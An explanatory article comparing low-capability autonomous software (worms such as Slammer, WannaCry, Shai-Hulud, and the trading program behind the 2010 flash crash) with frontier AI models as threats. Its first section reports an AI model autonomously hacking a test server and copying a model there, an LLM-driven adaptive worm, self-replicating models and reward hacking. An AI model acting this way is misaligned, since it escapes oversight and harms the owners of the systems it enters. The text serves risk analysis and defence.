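# Low-capability adaptive systems as a threat compared with frontier AI models

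## What counts as a low-capability adaptive system

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as four or five lines of print. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. It carried no destructive payload, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has skills that could not fit in 376 bytes, but in its plainest form it does nothing until a person types a request.

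Software can be dangerous because it acts on its own or because it is highly capable, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which deserves more attention. A low-capability adaptive system is software with narrow or weak skills that acts without human approval and changes what it does in response to feedback. A capable static model is a highly skilled AI model that acts only when a user sets it a task, and whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, do not change after release. The Slammer worm only partly fits the low-capability class, and explaining why requires distinguishing between terms that writing on the subject often uses loosely.

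### Capability, autonomy, adaptation, self-replication

Capability is how well a system performs tasks. A system is autonomous if it acts on the world without a person approving each step, adaptive if feedback changes its behaviour, and self-replicating if it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can use the same model and tools in the same surroundings and still choose how much the user has to do. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator (who directs the work and calls on the agent for help), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy on this scale if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a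 calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, draw a similar distinction for corporate use, with one five-step scale for what an agent can do and another for what its owner allows it to do. An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it may be given. A pattern-recognition model, on the lowest capability step, may only answer when a person calls it, and only a system able to run entire operations may receive full delegated authority. This seems sound advice for a company deciding what to deploy (the authors work at ExxonMobil), but people who release worms don't ask for permission. A worm has very low capability and the highest autonomy, a combination the limit forbids.

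According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Such an evaluation could rate a weak program as barely autonomous even if it never requests human input.

An older source of the confusion between autonomy and adaptation is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that standard Slammer had almost no autonomy, even though it spread around the world without anyone controlling it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists autonomy and adaptiveness as separate properties in its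 definition of an AI system. The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) illustrates adaptiveness with a speech recogniser that adjusts to one person's voice. Such a recogniser is adaptive but has little autonomy, because it acts only when its owner speaks.

Self-copying and adaptation are also separate properties. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that copies its own weight file makes a perfect copy, so it multiplies but cannot evolve. Selection needs differences among the copies, and there are none. Planners often improve bus timetables with genetic algorithms, which vary and select candidate schedules, so the timetables adapt even though they cannot copy themselves.

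None of these properties measures damage. Measuring it requires something like efficacy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe as a combination of an agent's control over its environment and how consequential that environment is. On their scale, an agent with very limited powers in the physical world gets the same score as one with moderate powers whose output reaches the world only through people. They contrast a financial program that recommends trades with an equally skilled one, as the two could be, that executes trades worth millions.

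### Four kinds of adaptation

Feedback can change what a system does in several ways:

- A fixed rule reacts to conditions: a driving program stops if the traffic light is red.
- A system learns from reward: a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles for ever and never finished the race.
- A language model reasons over new observations: a worm with a small model inside it examines each machine it reaches and composes an attack to suit.
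- Copies vary and selection keeps some of them: over 16 generations, tiny language models went from copying themselves exactly 5.5% of the time to 92%.

It is debatable whether the traffic-light rule counts as adaptive. The OECD mostly reserves "adaptiveness" for machine-learning systems that keep changing after release, whereas this rule stays fixed and only its behaviour changes with conditions. The wider definition is useful because fixed rules can form feedback loops, processes whose output returns as their input and so strengthens or weakens the next round. For example, when two pricing programs respond to each other's prices, rules that look harmless separately may produce a sequence of prices that neither programmer specified. The drawback of the wider definition is that it also covers thermostats, so adaptation alone cannot be what makes a system worrying.

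When a system learns, unexpected behavior can come from the program itself. The CoastRunners designers wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to collect points instead of finishing. Researchers call this reward hacking. Chan and colleagues, who use this example, also cite evidence that reward hacking can increase abruptly with larger models and longer training, because more capable models are better at finding ways to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. Low capability therefore offers some protection against reward hacking.

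Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built the worm in the list and ran it inside an isolated test network for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). It uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, that is small enough for a single graphics processor. The worm adapts while the model's weights stay fixed, because the surrounding software changes the text it gives the model, adding information such as the results of a scan or a record of a failed attack. A capable static model will also form an adaptive system, with no change to its weights, if it runs in a loop that feeds its results back to it without a person involved.

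Hintze's models, by contrast, change from one generation to the next. Each is a network of roughly 27,000 parameters that writes the program for training its child one character at a time, and writing errors serve as mutations. Every model gets the same computing budget, so those that copy accurately and with little computation leave more working descendants. Two errors, each deleting a line break, account for the rise to 92%. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with even simpler systems, random 32-byte programs, and found that copying and the solving of mathematical problems evolved together. Neither result required a clever initial replicator, though a flagship model wrote Hintze's first program. Evolution requires errors, but Hintze notes that selection tends to remove them, and that a language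 model can lower its mutation rate to zero and so may evolve until it can no longer adapt.

Software that adapts is hard to certify. The OECD observes that adaptation after release can invalidate assurances given at release, so a tester would have to vouch for every future version under every possible stream of data. It adds that a simple system still carries risk, though assurances about it may be easier to provide.

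Classic worms show none of these kinds of adaptation. Each shipped with a set of attacks fixed at design time, as Guan and colleagues put it, so patching a finite list of flaws was enough to interrupt their spread. Slammer had a single attack and kept scanning at full speed even while its own traffic congested the networks it needed. It was therefore not, strictly, a low-capability adaptive system, but worms of its type are useful because they show what autonomy and copying do without adaptation.

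### Where the examples fall

Systems can be sorted into four groups by whether their capability is high or low and whether they are both autonomous and adaptive. The examples so far cover every group except high-capability systems that are autonomous and adaptive. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) provide an example of that group in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6 one instruction and a command line. Excluding runs in which it refused, the model broke into a deliberately vulnerable test server and set up a working copy of another model there 81% of the time, with nobody approving the steps.

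| | Autonomy with adaptation absent | Autonomy with adaptation present |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A pattern-recognition model that returns a label when someone calls it | A worm that uses a small open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine |
| **High capability** | A frontier model that answers a user's request and then stops | Claude Opus 4.6 running as an agent that breaks into a server and installs a model there |

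The table has no column for systems that act alone without adapting, such as Slammer, or that adapt without acting alone, such as the speech recogniser. The dispute over priorities is about the top-right and bottom-left cells. Opus 4.6 running unsupervised has the dangerous features of both cells, and evidence about systems like it doesn't clearly favour either side.

"Low" is also relative to the frontier at a given date. In the same experiments, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of runs, level with GPT-5.4, a frontier model released two months earlier. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, succeeded in 6% and 0%. On this one task, against easy targets with no defences, a "low" system of 2026 therefore outperformed leading models from the year before. The label also depends on whether a model is tested with the software around it. Guan and colleagues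 attribute much of their worm's success to that software, which gives the model facts it lacks, and they argue that testers should evaluate the two together. The class is also wide. A pricing script of a few lines and a model with billions of parameters can both be "low" next to the frontier, and one safeguard is unlikely to suit both.

### The neglect claim and the capability-first claim

The idea that this class gets too little attention goes back to work such as Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper. They name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human intervening. Goal-directedness means acting as if built to achieve a measurable objective, and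 long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. Autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but they distinguish it from agency. Many factory robots, for example, are highly autonomous but affect only the product they are making.

The paper's discussion of slow harm is the part most relevant to weak systems. Decisions that look trivial one by one can add up to something destructive and hard to fix, even when each system involved has low stakes. The paper's example is a single rent-setting algorithm that might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States, an effect that would not require great skill. However, the paper as a whole is about machine-learning systems becoming more agentic, and it predicts that larger models and more training will push them that way. It supports the neglect claim only if one keeps the point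 about unsupervised decisions at scale and drops the link with growing capability.

The strongest form of the neglect claim is that damage depends mainly on reach, speed and whether anyone is in a position to intervene, and only loosely on skill. The Slammer worm had infected almost every machine it could before any network operator began to filter it. A weak system is cheap, can run on computers stolen from its victims and has no vendor who could switch it off. Yet developers tie their stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, the skill levels at which a safety framework requires more protection, and a system that stays weak never reaches one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) support thresholds, but in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* they warn that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities can sideline present hazards, including those from smaller,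 specialised tools. Guan and colleagues add that most evaluations of offensive hacking skill have tested closed commercial models and left the open-weight threat largely unexamined. The least supervised software therefore also gets the least scrutiny, and if it adapts after release, any check it passed may no longer be valid.

The argument for putting capability first rests on the worst possible outcome. The damage a weak system can do is limited by other people's software. A worm with a fixed list of attacks, for example, can't infect machines that are patched against them. A highly capable model has skills that apply across many fields, including mass killing. Raman and colleagues single out frontier models because they could lower the barriers for a terrorist or state-backed group planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They want limits that prevent such an attack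 rather than safeguards added after one. The model needs no autonomy for this, since its user supplies the aim and the persistence. Capability also strengthens the other properties. Opus 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often as the best small model in the break-in test, and when Hintze asked a range of models to write a self-replicating program, five of nine flagship models succeeded, while none of the eighteen smaller, locally run models did. On this view, the dangerous small systems of the future will have the skills of today's frontier models, so watching the frontier gives advance warning of them, and focusing on weak programs diverts attention from the one area where a single failure might be irreversible.

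## How simple worms spread and what stops them

A worm finds another machine, breaks in, copies itself across, and starts the copy, which then does the same. Once somebody has written the code that breaks in, the rest takes little skill. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, ran 99 parallel threads on each machine it infected. Each thread generated random internet addresses and tried the same attack on whatever answered. Almost all of these guesses failed, but each newly infected machine started guessing addresses too.

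### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found that a very simple equation gives a reasonable first approximation of Code Red's spread. It needs three quantities:

- i is the share of all vulnerable machines that already carry the worm, from 0 to 1.
- t is time, here in hours.
- β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine breaks into per hour at the start, when hardly any others carry the worm.

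Suppose there are N vulnerable machines, so that Ni of them carry the worm. Each one hits β vulnerable machines per hour, but a share i of those hits land on machines that already have the worm, so only β(1 − i) of them count. In a short time dt the number of infected machines therefore rises by Ni × β(1 − i) × dt. Dividing by N and by dt gives the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population that mixes at random:

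di/dt = βi(1 − i)

While i is tiny, 1 − i is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt = βi. Its solution is i = i₀e^(βt), where i₀ is the infected share at the start. That share doubles when e^(βt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Later, more and more hits land on machines that already have the worm, so growth slows and i levels off near 1.

N no longer appears in the equation, but the number of targets still matters because it affects β. For a worm that guesses addresses, β is the number of guesses per unit of time multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured about 4,000 guesses per second from the average infected machine in the early phase and recorded about 75,000 victims among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Those figures make β about 0.07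 per second and the doubling time about ten seconds. In their first report on the worm, Moore and colleagues gave a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. If the true number of victims was above 75,000, as they believe, the calculated doubling time would also be shorter than ten seconds.

So far nobody in the model cleans anything up. Suppose owners disinfect a share γ of the infected machines per hour:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

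At the start this is roughly (β − γ)i, which is positive only if β exceeds γ. An infected machine stays infected for 1/γ hours on average and passes the worm to β/γ others in that time. If β/γ is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and the worm dies out. If it is above one and cleaned machines remain vulnerable, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β. If owners also patch the machines they clean, fewer targets remain and β falls.

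Kephart and White modelled the spread of computer viruses as an epidemic on a network and showed that such a threshold exists. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which reviews this history, adds that the threshold falls toward zero in scale-free networks, where a few machines have very many connections. A heavily connected machine can infect many others before anyone cleans it, so an average clean-up rate that looks adequate may not stop the spread.

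### What the doubling time leaves for defenders

Twenty doublings turn one infected machine into 1,048,576, and the time this takes depends only on the doubling time. The table applies only while there are enough targets and network capacity for growth to continue. Its last column gives 1/β, which is how quickly, on average, owners would have to clean each infected machine to stop the worm from growing.

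| Worm | Early doubling time | One machine to a million | Clean-up time that halts growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Just under 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | About 12 hours | 53 minutes |
| Hypothetical slow worm | 3 days | 60 days | 4.3 days |

The Code Red figure is from Moore and colleagues. Staniford and colleagues fitted their curve to the probes arriving at one site and found that each infected server broke into about 1.8 others per hour. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles every 23 minutes and reaches a million in under eight hours. The difference hardly matters to a defender, because both figures leave an organised team some chance of acting during the outbreak if it notices in time. Noticing in time is hard because, after ten of the twenty doublings, the worm is on only about a thousand of the eventual million machines.

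Ordinary maintenance could be enough to stop the slow worm, but Slammer spread too fast for any human response to stop it. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

Slammer was no more sophisticated than Code Red but spread faster, largely because it was so small, about a tenth of Code Red's size. Both worms guessed addresses at random. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could attack, so network delays slowed it. Slammer fitted, with its addressing information, into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest machine observed sent 26,000 per second.

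### Morris, Code Red and Slammer

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely across the internet. It crossed the network within hours. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* lists three ways the worm got into computers, which were a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets an attacker's data overwrite memory the program relies on), a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail, and weak passwords.

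The Morris worm did its damage through a mistake about re-infection. It checked each machine it reached for a running copy of itself. Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he had it ignore that answer one time in seven and install itself anyway. That was far too often, and copies built up on the same machines until they were too slow to use. In the logistic equation, a second infection of the same machine is harmless, and Morris evidently expected it to do little harm in practice. The usual count of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, is a rough guess. The appeal court that upheld his conviction said that dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Programmers at several universities took the code apart and circulated fixes, and administrators cleared the worm within days.

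Code Red nearly failed because of a different kind of mistake. Every copy of the first version started its random number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order and infected few machines. A corrected version appeared on 19 July 2001 and infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. It was scheduled to attack the White House website. It stopped spreading at midnight, universal time, because its author had written in a shut-off, but by then it had found most of the servers it would have found without one.

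But some infected machines had wrong clocks, and they kept the worm alive until its code allowed it to spread again on 1 August. This time each infected server broke into about 0.7 others per hour instead of 1.8. Since the code was the same, Staniford and colleagues attribute the drop to a smaller pool of targets, and infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the eleven days between outbreaks. That was a fast response for the time, but it left enough vulnerable machines for a second outbreak.

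Slammer's author also made two mistakes in the formula that generated random addresses. One put in the wrong constant and the other left in a stray value, so any single copy would cycle through only part of the internet. The worm still spread because each copy started the formula from the number of milliseconds since its machine had been switched on, so different copies scanned different parts of the internet and together reached addresses that a single copy would have missed.

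Within about three minutes Slammer was sending 55 million probes per second, and its growth then slowed because the networks could not carry any more. If it had kept following the logistic equation, it would have reached 90% of its targets in under three minutes, but the measured time was up to ten minutes. The harm came from the traffic itself, which knocked out data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Infected sites were mostly cut off by their own traffic, since a single machine could fill an organisation's whole outgoing connection.

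Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which freed up the networks but came too late to limit its spread. The blocking was unusually easy because Slammer used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that hardly anyone needed for communication across the internet. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had attacked web servers, blocking its traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself. They add that a better-designed worm might have stopped probing after ten minutes and stayed hidden on more than 75,000 machines.

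### WannaCry and NotPetya

Slammer was destructive by accident, but two worms in 2017 were built to make data unusable. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) consider these two worms plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

WannaCry, released in May, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It reached about 230,000 machines in around seven hours, with a doubling time of roughly 1.2 hours. At that rate, the number of infected machines would grow less than 60-fold in seven hours, so WannaCry either began on thousands of machines or spread much faster at first.

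The WannaCry outbreak ended because of a check built into the worm. Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to reach a gibberish web address, and it stopped if the page was live. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the check and registered the address for a small fee. Encryption continued at a much slower rate, partly because some firewalls blocked the worm from reaching the address. Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. Hutchins has suggested that the worm got out slightly before it was ready.

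NotPetya followed in June. It also displayed a ransom note, but it made the whole disk unreadable, and paying could not restore the files. Its creators aimed it at Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk ran M.E.Doc, a local accounting program, on one computer in its Ukrainian operation, and through that machine the worm nearly wiped all of Maersk's data worldwide. One backup in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

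The estimate that NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines worldwide is unreliable. It starts from one anonymous expert's figure of 500,000 in Ukraine, which he extrapolated from the companies he had helped, and assumes that Ukraine had three quarters of all infections. NotPetya's own design was the main limit on its spread. It used its most powerful break-in method only to move within a network it had already entered, while WannaCry used the same method to spread from one network to another.

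### How far to trust the damage figures

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya $10 billion. They found only one academic study of NotPetya that explains its method. It adds the $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine to $7.3 billion in revenue lost by companies further down their supply chains. The total may be too high, since competitors probably picked up some of those sales, or too low, since it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company. A cruder calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. In the news article that reported the minister's claim, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary".

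No systematic study of WannaCry's cost exists. The $1 billion figure is a guess scaled up from the costs to English hospitals, and the GovAI researchers say they have little confidence in it. If each infection had cost about $17,000, as each NotPetya infection did, the total would be $4 billion, which they treat as the upper bound.

Damage estimates for older worms are less reliable. Those given for the SoBig worm at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One published figure for Melissa, a 1999 worm, exceeds $1 billion, while the figure in its author's plea agreement is more than $80 million. Many of the early estimates came from consultancies that did not publish their methods and may have had reasons to inflate them. Rankings of old worms by cost are therefore nearly worthless. Counts of infected machines are somewhat better, although the NotPetya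 count shows that they can be unreliable too.

GovAI's worst case for the 2017 worms is near $100 billion in damage, far below the $3.9 trillion implied by constant doubling. The higher figure assumes that WannaCry kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another thirteen hours, at a constant cost per machine. It would then have passed 400 million machines, roughly the number of computers then running a version of Windows it could attack. Halstead and Righetti reject this result, partly because constant doubling leaves out the factor (1 − i) in the logistic equation. They expect spread to have slowed substantially once a third to a half of the vulnerable machines had the worm. Defenders would also have unplugged and patched systems in the meantime, and a company that has shut down after losing a tenth of its computers loses much less from the rest. The insurer Lloyd's, using its own model of a similar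 worm, estimated damage of $85 billion to $193 billion.

That is ten to a hundred times the damage the two worms did, and modest changes would have been enough to cause it. WannaCry's developers would have had to leave out the kill switch, and NotPetya's would have had to let their best break-in method work between networks as well as inside them. People who think simple systems get too little attention can fairly cite this as evidence, because with the same break-in method, a few design choices decided whether the damage was nearer $1 billion or $100 billion.

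### Patches and borrowed exploits

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the break-in method. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, and the worms that spread furthest since 2001 mostly used flaws or exploits that other people had discovered or developed. David Litchfield, a professional security researcher, discovered the flaw that Slammer used. The security company eEye discovered and published the one that Code Red used. WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017, about a month before WannaCry appeared.

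GovAI's report links WannaCry to North Korea and takes the attack as some evidence that the country could not produce exploits of this quality itself. The two worms were simple programs, but they used exploits developed by one of the most capable hacking organisations in the world. This weakens them as evidence that low capability is enough for great harm. The GovAI researchers regard developing such exploits as the main bottleneck for destructive worms. But the exploits had to be developed only once. After they leaked, even a worm whose makers had left in a way to stop it could reach hundreds of thousands of computers.

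A fixed exploit also becomes less effective over time. Microsoft had patched Slammer's flaw about six months before the worm appeared, and patches for the flaw behind the 2017 worms were available one to two months ahead. The outbreaks happened because owners were slow to install them. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users had applied a patch after around 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of patches for widely used software are now plausibly installed within two weeks to three months. A worm that cannot find a new exploit has to do its damage in that time. Its β falls as machines are patched, until owners clean up infections faster than the worm spreads.

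Other defences have improved as well. Microsoft reported no known WannaCry infections on Windows 10, its newest system at the time. Modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one device suddenly probing a whole network, so it can sometimes catch a worm that uses an unknown flaw. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. From 2009 to 2025, only WannaCry and NotPetya caused data damage worth $1 billion or more. GovAI's report uses a damage range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a severe worm released today. According to the report, such a worm would have to be more complex than the two from 2017.

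### Shai-Hulud and stolen credentials

A more recent family of worms spreads through the ready-made packages that programmers install, rather than through a software flaw that somebody can patch. Most JavaScript packages come from npm, a public registry that GitHub runs, and a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through it in September 2025.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how the worm spreads. It searches a developer's computer for credentials, such as the access tokens that let a program log in to GitHub or a cloud service. It sends these to the attacker and posts them publicly. It then logs in to npm as the developer, inserts itself into the developer's other packages and publishes the new versions. When another developer installs one of them, an installation script starts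 the worm on that computer. Because the worm has to wait for each installation, it cannot spread from any one machine as fast as Slammer did, but a popular package reaches many computers without the worm having to guess addresses.

The worm compromised more than 500 packages. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company interrupted it by removing those packages from the registry and blocking uploads that contained recognisable traces of the worm. This was possible because every copy had to pass through npm, whereas Slammer had no central point where it could be blocked.

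Attackers kept using the method after the worm's copies were removed. On 11 May 2026 they got into the publishing system of TanStack, a popular set of web development tools. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes and of 169 by the end of the day. A variant called ChainDrop followed in August. It started from one maintainer's hijacked GitHub account and reached more than 430 packages, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). A government advisory, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), counts over 1,300 package versions with a combined two billion downloads a month. The two billion figure is the packages' normal traffic, so it indicates exposure but gives little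 idea of how many machines ran the worm.

The first poisoned releases of ChainDrop carried valid signatures because the attackers had published them through the project's own automated system. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that the technique was not new. The worm could spread without a new technique because each infected developer may hold keys to further packages, which it can use to infect more developers. To stop the spread, each affected organisation must itself replace every credential the worm might have read.

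By July 2026 GitHub had made several changes that slow this loop. The new version of npm turns off installation scripts by default, so installing a package no longer starts the worm. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool, waits three days before it proposes a new release, which gives others time to spot a malicious one. Maintainers can also require a second human approval before a package is published. In the growth equation, these measures lower β, while new tools for revoking stolen credentials raise γ. However, the human approval is optional, and ChainDrop still spread in August. A month later, a payload that researchers had already documented appeared in four more npm releases after a gap of 111 days (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

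## How automated trading turns a sale into a crash

A chain reaction like a worm outbreak can also spread through a market, among programs that never copy themselves and that different firms wrote separately. These programs affect each other only through the price. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level, and lenders' software sells a borrower's holdings once they have lost too much value. A fall in the price triggers some of these sales, which push the price lower and trigger more. Programs that normally buy can deepen the fall by switching off, because with fewer buyers each sale moves the price further.

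### The loop gain

Whether the falls die out depends on the loop gain g, which is the size of the further fall that each fall causes, as a fraction of the one before. If g is 0.5, a fall of 1% causes another of 0.5%, which causes another of 0.25%, and so on. For a first fall of 1%, the total in per cent is

S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying both sides by g gives the same series without its first term, so S − gS = 1 and

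S = 1/(1 − g)

This holds only when g is below 1. If g is 1 or more, every fall causes another at least as large, and the total has no limit. The sum adds the percentage falls instead of compounding them, which is accurate enough for small falls.

| Loop gain | Falls that follow the first 1% | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125%, … | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9%, 0.81%, 0.73%, … | 10% |
| 1 | 1%, 1%, 1%, … | No limit |

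Small changes in g matter much more when g is near 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total fall from 2% to about 2.2%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10% to 20%. Interrupting the loop also helps more when the gain is high. At a gain of 0.9, the first five falls add up to 4.1%, so halting trading then avoids more than half of the damage. The same halt avoids almost nothing at a gain of 0.5, because the first five falls already add up to 1.9%. The gain corresponds to β/γ in a worm outbreak, the number of other machines that each infected machine infects early on, and the threshold for both is one.

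Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, writes the gain as the product of how far each dollar of forced selling moves the price and how many dollars of forced selling a given fall triggers. Suppose that $1 billion of forced selling lowers the price by 2%, and that a 1% fall triggers $250 million of forced selling. That $250 million lowers the price by another 0.5%, so the gain, g, is 0.5. Now suppose that some buyers leave, and $1 billion of selling lowers the price by 3.6% instead. With the same selling rules, the gain rises to 0.9, and the total fall, including the initial 1%, grows from 2% to 10%.

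Real prices eventually stop falling because sellers run out of things to sell, bargain hunters arrive or the exchange stops trading, each of which lowers g. The practical concern is how far the price falls before then.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. The staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the report's chronology.

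The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been unusually volatile all day, and buyers were already becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed. This low-capability adaptive system followed a fixed rule and responded only to trading volume.

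At first other traders absorbed the selling. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which carried the fall from the futures market into the stock market. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds and hold very little, also bought. They soon had all the contracts they wanted and started selling, but few other buyers remained, so they sold largely to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their holdings.

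This passing back and forth counted as trading volume, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this mechanism as central to the official account.

If each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches somebody who keeps it, every sale adds m contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling 0.09 × m more. If m is 5, the loop gain is 0.45, and the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would if its own sales did not affect volume. If m is 10, the gain is 0.9 and it sells ten times as fast. The gain reaches 1 when m is just above 11. These values of m are illustrative, but they show that a 9% rule is cautious only while contracts stay with the people who buy them.

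By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply again. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard takes effect when a chain of stop-loss orders is about to move the price by more than a set amount, which was 6 index points at the time. During a pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no sale goes through, so no sale can trigger another. An auction then sets the reopening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini's price steadied and began to rise.

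Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors, whose stop-loss orders had triggered sales when there were almost no buyers. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price.

### What the account records show, and who was to blame

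Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, with the account on each side. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers, who also make money as intermediaries between buyers and sellers, never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. These two groups of intermediaries together could not have filled that gap within their usual limits. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time filled most of it.

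The researchers then compared, second by second, how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price. On ordinary days these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. They kept doing so during the crash, while the slower market makers' holdings began to move differently with the price. An inspector who had tested the fastest programs one at a time on 5 May would therefore have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash, with no sign that one was coming. The paper doesn't settle what caused the crash, because it measures how holdings and prices moved together and its data exclude orders that never led to a trade.

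Blame remains in dispute. The joint report did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. According to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company said that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and to how quickly arbitrageurs spread the shock to other markets.

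The market data company Nanex argued that the fund only posted offers for others to accept, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders demanded an immediate sale. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. The following year he pleaded guilty to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders.

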